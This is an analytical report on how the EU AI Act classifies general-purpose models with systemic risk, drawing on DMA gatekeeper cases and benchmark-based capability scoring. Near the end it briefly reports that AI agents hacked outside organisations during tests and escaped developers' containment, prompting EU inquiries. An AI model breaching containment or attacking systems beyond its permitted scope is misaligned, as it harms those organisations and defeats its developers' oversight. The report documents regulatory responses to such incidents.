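In September 2023 the Commission designated six gatekeepers for 22 services, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek*. The Commission also opened market investigations into four other services that had met the numerical thresholds: Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising. On 12 February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate any of the four, according to Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations*.

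The investigations took a little over five months. The whole process took about seven, counting from July 2023, when Apple and Microsoft notified the services, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services*. The Commission heard from other interested parties and an advisory committee before deciding.

Silicon Republic reported that Microsoft had pointed to Bing's small share of the search market compared with Google's. A provider whose AI model exceeds 10^25 FLOP but performs far below the leading models could make a similar argument, because Bing also met an absolute threshold despite being minor compared with its rivals.

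Waiting for a decision was much less of a burden for Apple and Microsoft than it would be for an AI provider. A gatekeeper's duties apply only to services named in a designation decision, so the two companies had no such duties for these four services while the Commission investigated. Under the AI Act, a provider's duties apply as soon as its model crosses the threshold.

### ByteDance's challenge

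ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it wasn't a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments nine weeks later without opening an investigation. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but asked the General Court to annul the decision.

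In July 2024 the court dismissed the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024) summarises the main arguments. ByteDance claimed that it had little impact on the EU market because its turnover there was low and most of its market value came from China. The court answered that its global value and large number of EU users reflected its financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. ByteDance also argued that many TikTok users used other social networks too, and that competitors had successfully copied its features. The court gave more weight to TikTok's growth to half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, despite this competition.

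The dispute over the standard of proof matters most for the AI Act. ByteDance said that raising doubts about the presumptions should be enough to obtain an investigation. The EU General Court disagreed, relying on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". It held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question.

The court didn't require the company to disprove the presumptions conclusively. It also held that the Commission can't dismiss evidence just because it isn't expressed in figures. The court rejected a reading of one passage in the preamble that would have let a company contest its "durable position" only by disputing how many years it had met the user thresholds. That reading would have made the presumption impossible to rebut in practice.

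ByteDance appealed in September 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application for an interim order*). At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70 to 80 per cent of TikTok's users were also on other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

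On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended that the judges dismiss the appeal. Judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, and they should rule in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard but require the Commission to open an investigation whenever a company meets it, although under the DMA the Commission only "may" do so. Schrepel criticizes the standard's origins. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase and found it only in the ByteDance judgment itself. He also notes that in ordinary EU competition law, the authority has the burden of proof and companies can produce new evidence even in court, whereas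 Biondi thinks all rebuttal evidence under the DMA must come with the notification.

That last point could hurt AI providers more than platforms. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, providers are also meant to present their arguments with the notification. If the Court of Justice adopts Biondi's view and later reads the AI Act the same way, a provider might have to make its full case before training and be unable to add test results from the finished model. A platform can at least attach several years of user data. An AI provider might be able to use its right to respond to a draft rejection to submit new results, but the guidelines don't address this.

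Court cases are also slow compared with AI development. The General Court took eight months to rule on ByteDance's case under an expedited procedure, and had refused interim measures in February 2024. ByteDance was designated more than three years ago, and its appeal has lasted more than two years. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues found, the training compute of notable models would rise by a factor of 64 to 125 in three years. A similar case about an AI model could clarify the law for later models, but the model in dispute would probably be obsolete by the final judgment.

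### What does not carry over to AI

User numbers are easier to measure than model capabilities. The General Court's observation that TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook was easy to understand. A claim that one model is half as capable as its rival is harder to interpret, because the result depends on which benchmarks are used and how they are run.

Even user numbers can be hard to agree on, as a case under the Digital Services Act shows. The Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how Technius, the company behind the video site Stripchat, reported about 31 million users while the Commission arrived at about 62 million. Technius had excluded some visitors who left after viewing one page, but the Commission thought its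 data had already left them out. Technius later revised its figure to about 37 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could reject the company's adjustment if it gave sufficient reasons.

If two careful counts of the same visitors can differ by a factor of two, the Commission should expect wider disagreement over what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do.

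The parties may also disagree about what counts as one product. In July 2026 the General Court agreed with the Commission that the versions of Apple's App Store for different devices were a single service, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported. For AI, the Commission's guidelines settle the nearest equivalent question by treating all of a provider's later versions of a model as the same model.

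A mistaken exemption may also be harder to undo for an AI model than for a platform. If the Commission wrongly exempts a platform, it can designate the platform a year later and impose the duties then. If it wrongly exempts a model that the provider releases for anyone to download, it can reverse the decision but can't recall the copies. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble, early information is especially important for planned open-source releases, because the necessary measures may be harder to apply afterwards. This is a good argument for being stricter with AI exemptions than with gatekeeper exemptions, at least when the provider plans an open release.

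### The request for a capability-based exit

Some in the industry want an easier route. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register from before the duties began in August 2025, asks for an optional capability-based alternative to the compute thresholds. It calls capability evaluations the best metric but concedes that relying on benchmarks alone would offer little legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and there are no standard methods.

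The problem is that the capability test would be optional. A provider whose model exceeded 10^25 FLOP but scored poorly would choose the capability test, while one whose model scored well on less compute would stay with the compute threshold. The option would therefore remove models from the strict rules without adding any, and the Commission would have to find dangerous models below the threshold itself.

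A related proposal in the same document shows how much the details of a capability test matter. A draft of the EU's code of practice would have let companies skip some safety work on a modified model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on all state-of-the-art general benchmarks. The submission would require this only for a majority of relevant categories, and it suggests six, including long-context reasoning, autonomy and software engineering. A modified model could then pass that part of the test by matching the original in four categories, even if it was better at autonomy and software engineering, which both matter a great deal for cyberattacks.

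A broader objection to easy exits is that they could leave the presumption with no effect. The provider chooses the tests, runs them and sees the results before it files. Evidence about capabilities is often inconclusive, so if raising doubts were enough to rebut the presumption, almost any provider could do it. The Commission would then have to prove what each model can do, which is the work the presumption exists to spare it. The General Court rejected the lower standard ByteDance argued for because of the DMA's wording, not because of this concern, but the ruling still protects against easy exits.

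The industry's complaint is still partly justified, because a provider that has to rely on forecasts may be unable to meet a high standard even when its model is weak. To address this, the Commission could keep the standard but let providers submit a second set of arguments after training ends and have independent testers repeat the key evaluations.

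## Designating a model below the figure

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission must itself find that a model below 10^25 FLOP has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities before the strict rules apply.

Read literally, Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission if it knows that its 5 × 10^24 FLOP model matches the leading models. If the provider doesn't, the Commission can designate the model under the same paragraph once it learns of it. But few providers are likely to notify, and the definition is vague enough that an honest provider could conclude its model falls just short. The main route is therefore Article 52(4), under which the Commission acts on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of scientists.

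The Act's text and its preamble set different standards for equivalence. Article 51 compares a model's capabilities with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. Recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold". In 2024 these were largely the same models. The threshold now also covers older models that the most advanced ones have long surpassed, so a new model could equal the weakest model above the threshold and still be far from the frontier. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so Article 51's stricter comparison should prevail.

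It's also unclear what "impact" means, because the condition it refers back to mentions only capabilities. Recital 111 suggests it means a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach. On that reading, the Commission could designate a mediocre model that thousands of businesses depend on. But the provider could reasonably object that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission would be safer using reach to support a case based on capabilities than relying on reach alone.

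### The scientific panel and its alerts

The panel is one of three advisory bodies under the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The others are the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Advisory Forum, which includes industry and civil society. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026.

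The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the scientific panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if suitable people apply, and nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, of whom 49 are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests.

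Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It may do so if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model in Article 51. The alert must name the provider's point of contact, set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information its members have gathered themselves.

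A simple majority of all members must approve an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

Getting evidence from inside a company is harder. If the member leading a task wants the Commission to demand a provider's documents, a third of the panel must first agree, and the AI Office must then find the request necessary and proportionate. Only the lead member and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see what the company hands over, so most of the people voting on an alert would have to trust their colleagues' account of it. Many alerts will probably rely on public evidence, such as published benchmark results or tests that the members ran on a released model, in which case the panel could say little about unreleased models.

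The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until the information arrives. Under the European Commission's rules, the office then either closes the alert or uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which cover requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures. It must inform the AI Board before using these powers.

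The provisions on alerts aren't quite consistent. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets Article 51 would seem more relevant to classifying it. Designation isn't among the measures in Articles 91 to 93, so the procedure has no obvious place for an alert convincing enough to justify designation without further investigation. The Commission can decline to act whatever the panel advises, but it can also always act on its own initiative, so neither problem should block a designation.

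An alert still helps the Commission by making an investigation easier to justify. Article 92 otherwise allows evaluations to check a provider's compliance or to investigate risks from models that already have systemic-risk status. A model below the threshold might not fit either purpose, but Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers to assess the alert itself. For such an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code, up to everything the provider's own staff can see, and appoint panel members directly to carry out the tests.

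### The seven criteria

Annex XIII, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists what the Commission must take into account.

| Criterion | How it could help | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Gives a rough idea of the model's scale | A recent small model can outperform an older large one |
| (b) Quality or size of the dataset | May explain strong results from modest compute | The annex suggests counting tokens for size but offers no measure of quality |
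| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Shows how close the model is to the threshold | A low figure can make an efficiently trained model look weak |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Allows comparison within a field, such as models of biological sequences | Article 51 sets no separate figure for any field |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Gives the most direct evidence of capability | Results depend on the choice of tests |
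| (f) High impact on the EU market due to reach | Creates a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A business can have access to a model without depending on it |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Shows how many people a failure might affect | The annex gives no figure |

The first three criteria mostly describe what went into the model. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP will often look unremarkable on them, so the Commission would have to explain why the other evidence outweighs them.

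Criterion (d) is the Commission's best basis for designating specialised models. The protein-design model ESM3 would look weak compared with the leading chatbots but strong compared with other biological models. The Commission would still have to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model.

The two criteria on reach can understate how widely an open model is used. They count registered users, but someone who downloads a model's weights from a public website may never register with the provider. A model with a million downloads could therefore have almost no registered users.

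The annex assigns no weights to the criteria. Suppose one company trains a model of 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It scores within a few points of the leading models on benchmarks, but it came out last week and has hardly any registered users. Another company's model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores far behind, but 25,000 European businesses have access to it. An official who counted the criteria would probably designate the second model, which used more compute and has more users, although the first is much closer to having high-impact capabilities. An official who put benchmarks first would choose the first model. The annex rules out neither approach, and Recital 111 provides only for an "overall assessment".

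This freedom lets the Commission respond to a model that nobody anticipated. Fixed weights would soon go out of date, much as the compute threshold has. But neither company in the example can tell in advance whether the strict rules will apply to it. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty with a delegated act under Article 52(4), which lets it specify and update the criteria. This appears to be the work it reportedly gave a lower priority in 2026.

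### The decision and how a provider can get out of it

Article 52 sets no deadline for a designation and no procedure for hearing the provider. The procedural regulation of July 2026 gives companies at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and a right to see the file, but only in proceedings that could end in a fine. A provider facing designation has to rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives a general right to a hearing and access to its file.

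Article 52 doesn't provide a transition period either, so a designated provider would apparently have to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and secure it from the day the decision takes effect, even if it had never expected to be covered. The Digital Services Act gives companies four months to comply. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, and that the company has until January 2027 to comply. That designation depended on user numbers and covers a service, so it doesn't classify any of OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

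The Commission must add the model to a public list and keep the list up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A business that builds products on the model could then see that its supplier has extra duties.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but Article 52(5), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires the request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A provider that wants to argue that the Commission misread the original test results must instead go to the EU's General Court, normally within two months of learning of the decision. The Commission must take a reassessment request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

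The most common new reason will probably be that other models have improved. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues found, the training compute of notable models roughly doubles every six months, so a model that was level with the leaders could be well behind within a year. That is a good reason for lifting the designation if the Commission was concerned about the model's general capability, but not if it was concerned that the model could help someone make a pathogen, because better models elsewhere don't make this one any safer.

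If the Commission instead designates a model under Article 52(1) because the provider failed to notify, the text gives the provider no right to ask for a reassessment. This may be a deliberate penalty for not notifying, but it means that one provider could ask for a reassessment while another with an identical model could not.

### Predictability and court review

No court has reviewed a designation under the AI Act. In technically complex cases, the EU courts usually leave the Commission some room for judgement, but they check that the facts are accurate and that the evidence is complete and supports the conclusion. Because the criteria are unweighted, a designation is harder to predict and to overturn. A provider can't win simply by showing that it would have balanced the criteria differently. It would do better to show that the Commission ignored a criterion, used a faulty test or gave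 poor reasons.

The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission designate a service that doesn't meet all the numerical thresholds, and the Commission has used this power on iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. It opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. It found that iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users, and that its end users were close to the threshold and likely to increase. It also found that customers were tied to Apple's wider range of products and that developers had too much to lose by ignoring them. Apple had six months to comply.

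In that case the service had narrowly missed one threshold and far exceeded another, and the Commission could explain why the shortfall didn't matter. The AI equivalent would be a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the leading models. It would be much harder to justify designating a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that is strong in only one field.

MetLife, a large American insurer, shows how a designation can fail in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a financial company other than a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or the nature of its business could threaten US financial stability. The law requires FSOC to consider ten factors, plus any others it finds appropriate, but assigns them no weights.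 FSOC designated MetLife in December 2014, and the company sued.

On 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned MetLife's designation, for reasons other than the missing weights. FSOC's 2012 guidance had sorted the factors into those concerning how much damage a company's distress would do to others and those concerning how vulnerable the company was to distress. For MetLife, FSOC assumed the distress and assessed only the damage. The judge held that it had departed from its own guidance without admitting or explaining the change. She also found that it had not properly estimated the losses MetLife's distress would cause, and that it should have considered what designation would cost the company.

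The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning. FSOC had designated three other companies, AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, and it released all of them between 2016 and 2018.

The ruling doesn't bind anyone in Europe, but EU law treats guidance very similarly. Once the Commission publishes rules on how it will use a power, the EU courts expect it to follow them or justify the departure. If it explained how it would apply Annex XIII, providers could better predict its decisions and would have a stronger basis for challenging them. The risk of such challenges gives the Commission a reason to publish nothing, but a vague policy leaves it without a tested method to defend when a provider sues. A reasonable compromise would be guidance describing a few combinations of evidence that would normally be enough to designate a model, such as frontier-level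 scores on several independent tests.

The part of the ruling about costs is less likely to apply directly in the EU, because it depended on the wording of American law. A provider in the EU could make a similar argument under the principle of proportionality, which requires that a measure go no further than its purpose requires. The argument would be strongest for a small company facing the full set of duties without a transition period.

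### When the designation comes too late

The test results that would justify a designation are available only after training, when the provider may be about to release the model. Below 10^25 FLOP, a provider that doesn't expect to match the leading models has no duty to report its training run, so the Commission may not learn of the model until its public release.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on 1 March. Independent testers report frontier-level results on 20 March, and by 20 April a majority of the panel has approved an alert. The AI Office processes it by 4 May, requests documents, evaluates the model and designates it at the end of July, five months after release. By then thousands of people could have copies beyond the Commission's reach, and some might have trained the model further or removed its safeguards. Designation could take longer, since the investigation of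 iPadOS alone took almost eight months.

The delay matters less for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, because the provider can still add filters or stop offering the model. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict its availability in the EU. People may already have misused the model by then.

Designating an open model late would still have some value, although securing weights that are already public would achieve nothing. The provider would have to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, which could help others prepare. Because the Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, the duties should also apply to updates the provider hasn't released yet.

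The regulation of July 2026 lets the European Commission act faster where there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power is difficult to use against a model below the threshold because the provider has few duties to break until the Commission designates the model. The Commission could argue that the provider should have notified it because the model already had high-impact capabilities, but it would need evidence of those capabilities before release.

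Requiring a short notice at a lower figure, such as 10^24 FLOP, with none of the other duties, would give the AI Office time to ask questions before release. This would fit Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only light obligations. It would probably require amending the Act, because Article 52 ties notification to high-impact capabilities. The notice would still not cover specialised models smaller than ESM3, which might need a separate, lower figure.

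### Practice up to December 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 to August 2026, the year before its investigative powers began. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 include the power to evaluate a model before release. This could ease the timing problem, provided the Commission knows the model exists.

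The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to a law firm's article on the legal news site Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The office is using these requests to check whether providers are complying with existing duties, not to classify new models.

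After AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The same doubt would affect the designation of an unreleased model. If the Act doesn't cover a model during testing, the Commission can't designate it then, when designation would be most useful.

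The panel has since helped to write questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they changed as a result. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and particular risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

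As of late November 2026, the Commission's public pages on the AI Act showed no list of systemic-risk models, no designations and no qualified alerts. The panel could have sent an alert privately, since its rules don't expressly require it to publish one. The missing list is harder to explain, because providers have had to notify the Commission of models above the threshold since August 2025. Article 52(6) requires a list even if the Commission hasn't designated any models below the threshold.

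The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent testers work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's to its staff and unreleased models. These evaluations could reveal dangerous capabilities before release, but the workshop is about models that already have systemic-risk status. A company whose models have all stayed below 10^25 FLOP would normally have no such testers on site.

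## Measuring capability well enough to trigger a legal duty

To exempt a model above the compute threshold or designate one below it, the Commission has to compare the model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The AI Act requires it to use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" but names none. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe one in detail in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Like Erben and colleagues, they wrote as outside experts for the JRC. Each model would take a set of standard tests. The regulator would combine the results into one score and compare it with that of a reference model, a known model that it considers borderline.

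### How the score works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basket of six. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a well-known mathematics set, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent, using software tools over many steps to fix bugs or build machine-learning systems. Both are expensive to run, so Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only part of each, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. As a rough limit, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

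They first put all the benchmarks on a common scale, so that one with widely scattered results doesn't dominate, and then combine the results using principal component analysis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so if each model is a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark, the points form a long, thin cloud. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs along the cloud's longest direction. A model's position on that line is its score, which they interpret as a measure of general capability.

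They tried the method in early 2025 on 33 models, using only the first four benchmarks. The resulting formula, with each benchmark result written as a fraction, is:

score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The constant 5.25 sets the average model's score to zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' results varied least on it, so each percentage point is a larger share of the spread between models. An extra ten points there raises the score by about 0.33. Once the results are put on a common scale, the four benchmarks count almost equally. The score accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the models' results, so replacing four numbers with one loses almost a third of that variation.

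The paper uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as its reference model. GPT-4o scored 0.99, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. The paper says this choice is only an illustration and that the regulator should make the real one.

Weak models wouldn't have to take every test. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro could stop there. The next thresholds are 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5, and only models that got past these would take the remaining tests and receive a combined score. The proposal is unclear on whether a model would be excused for missing either threshold or only for missing both. The screening works well on the proposal's own data, where it would not have excused any of the nine models that scored at or above the cut-off.

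### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, shows how a capability score and a compute threshold can give different results. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, a figure that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) also gives. The usual rule of thumb, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, puts its training compute at 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU threshold.

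| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 0.551 | 0.359 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 0.662 | 0.452 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.829 |
| Combined score | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | Not published | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

For DeepSeek-V3 the formula gives 2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 = 1.81. The table shows 1.83 because it uses unrounded weights. The model passes all the screening steps, and either score is well above the cut-off.

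Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute but falls short of the capability cut-off. If GPT-4o was the right reference model in early 2025, the compute presumption wrongly covered Llama and missed the stronger model.

The numbers behind this comparison are rough. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a proof of concept with "many known failures". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is also listed at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That can't be right, and the figure may be one of the missing results that the researchers estimated. Errors like these affect the weights as well as the rankings, so a regulator would have to collect the data again before using the formula.

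Principal component analysis might be unnecessary. A plain average of the four results gives DeepSeek-V3 0.72, GPT-4o 0.64 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.59, which leads to the same decisions. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a version of this as a simpler alternative and think it would lose very little accuracy. An average would also be much easier to explain to a judge.

The ranking was largely stable in two tests. About 98 per cent of pairs of models stayed in the same order when random errors of typically 2.5 percentage points were added to every result, and about 96 per cent did when one benchmark was removed. But a legal trigger depends on which side of the line a model falls. Mistral Large, a French model, scored 0.94, only 0.05 below the cut-off. Errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark would typically move a score by about 0.13, which is enough to put Mistral Large on the other side. A regulator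 could deal with this by repeating the tests for any model close to the line.

### When benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being useful when all the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated and replace it once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its next generation of models, compares V4-Pro with five rivals from the first half of 2026. The comparison includes three of the six benchmarks in the basket.

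| Benchmark | Three best results (per cent) | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 91.0, 89.1, 87.5 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 94.3, 93.0, 91.3 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8, 80.6, 80.6 | No |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are the furthest from 100 per cent, yet they separate these models the least, with all four published results within 0.6 points of one another. The proposal allows the regulator to lower the ceiling if it finds that some tasks have faulty answers, but the ceiling would have to fall below 82 per cent before the rule applied. It would be better to replace a benchmark when the gaps between leading models are no larger than the normal variation between test runs.

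The problem with HumanEval and MATH-level-5, half of the four-benchmark formula, is instead that they are probably out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated. In their data from that February, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 per cent on HumanEval and 95 per cent on MATH-level-5. DeepSeek didn't use either benchmark to compare its finished model with rivals, and reported HumanEval and the full MATH set only for base models, which have had no training beyond the main run.

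The GPT-4o cut-off is out of date too. GLM-5.1 scored lowest in DeepSeek's comparison on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, with about 86 per cent on each. Even if it had been no better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming, its combined score would have been about 2.7. Every model in the comparison would have exceeded the cut-off, and newer models have come out since.

### What "most advanced" means

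The proposal is therefore to update the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. Each time, the regulator would place the cut-off between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. This is circular because the regulator has to decide which models belong to the group before it can calculate the cut-off meant to identify them.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models counted as having high-impact capabilities. With o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two did, and DeepSeek-V3 was not one of them. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

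A regulator could avoid the circularity by defining the group as a fixed number of models, such as the top ten, or as all models within a certain distance of the leader. It could also cover any model that matches what the best model could do six months earlier. But this too depends on who does the measuring. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the leaders. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and put it about eight months behind. A six-month rule would therefore cover the model under DeepSeek's estimate but not under CAISI's.

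### Open models near the threshold in 2026

DeepSeek publishes enough about its models for others to estimate their compute, and its three 2026 models show that compute and capability are now only loosely connected. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report for the newest model, gives results for the base versions of all three.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
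| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| MMLU-Pro, base model | 68.3% | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval, base model | 69.5% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| MATH, base model | 57.4% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts), base model | 30.1% | 55.2% | 42.3% |

V4-Pro's pre-training used just under 10^25 FLOP. Later training also counts, and an extra 3 per cent would take the total over the threshold. If later training took the same share as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption probably applies.

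V4.1-Flash is more clearly below the threshold. DeepSeek would have had to use more compute after pre-training than during it to reach 10^25 FLOP. The base model used less than half of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, yet it scores slightly higher than V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval and slightly lower on MATH. It is much worse only at recalling facts, an ability DeepSeek links to model size. DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to better training data, and a FLOP count does not measure data quality.

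It's less certain that V4.1-Flash is among the most advanced models. DeepSeek claims from its own tests that the finished version matches leading closed models on most benchmarks, but admits that it trails them on agent tasks that require expert scientific knowledge. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that early outside tests suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in capability. DeepSeek has also released the weights for anyone to download. The Commission would have good reason to test a model like this, but the published results alone wouldn't justify designating it.

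### Safety benchmarks

A general score can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. The formula couldn't rate ESM3, the protein-design model, because ESM3 doesn't answer exam questions. In another study for the JRC, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that adds safety benchmarks to the capability score. These benchmarks test for particular harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

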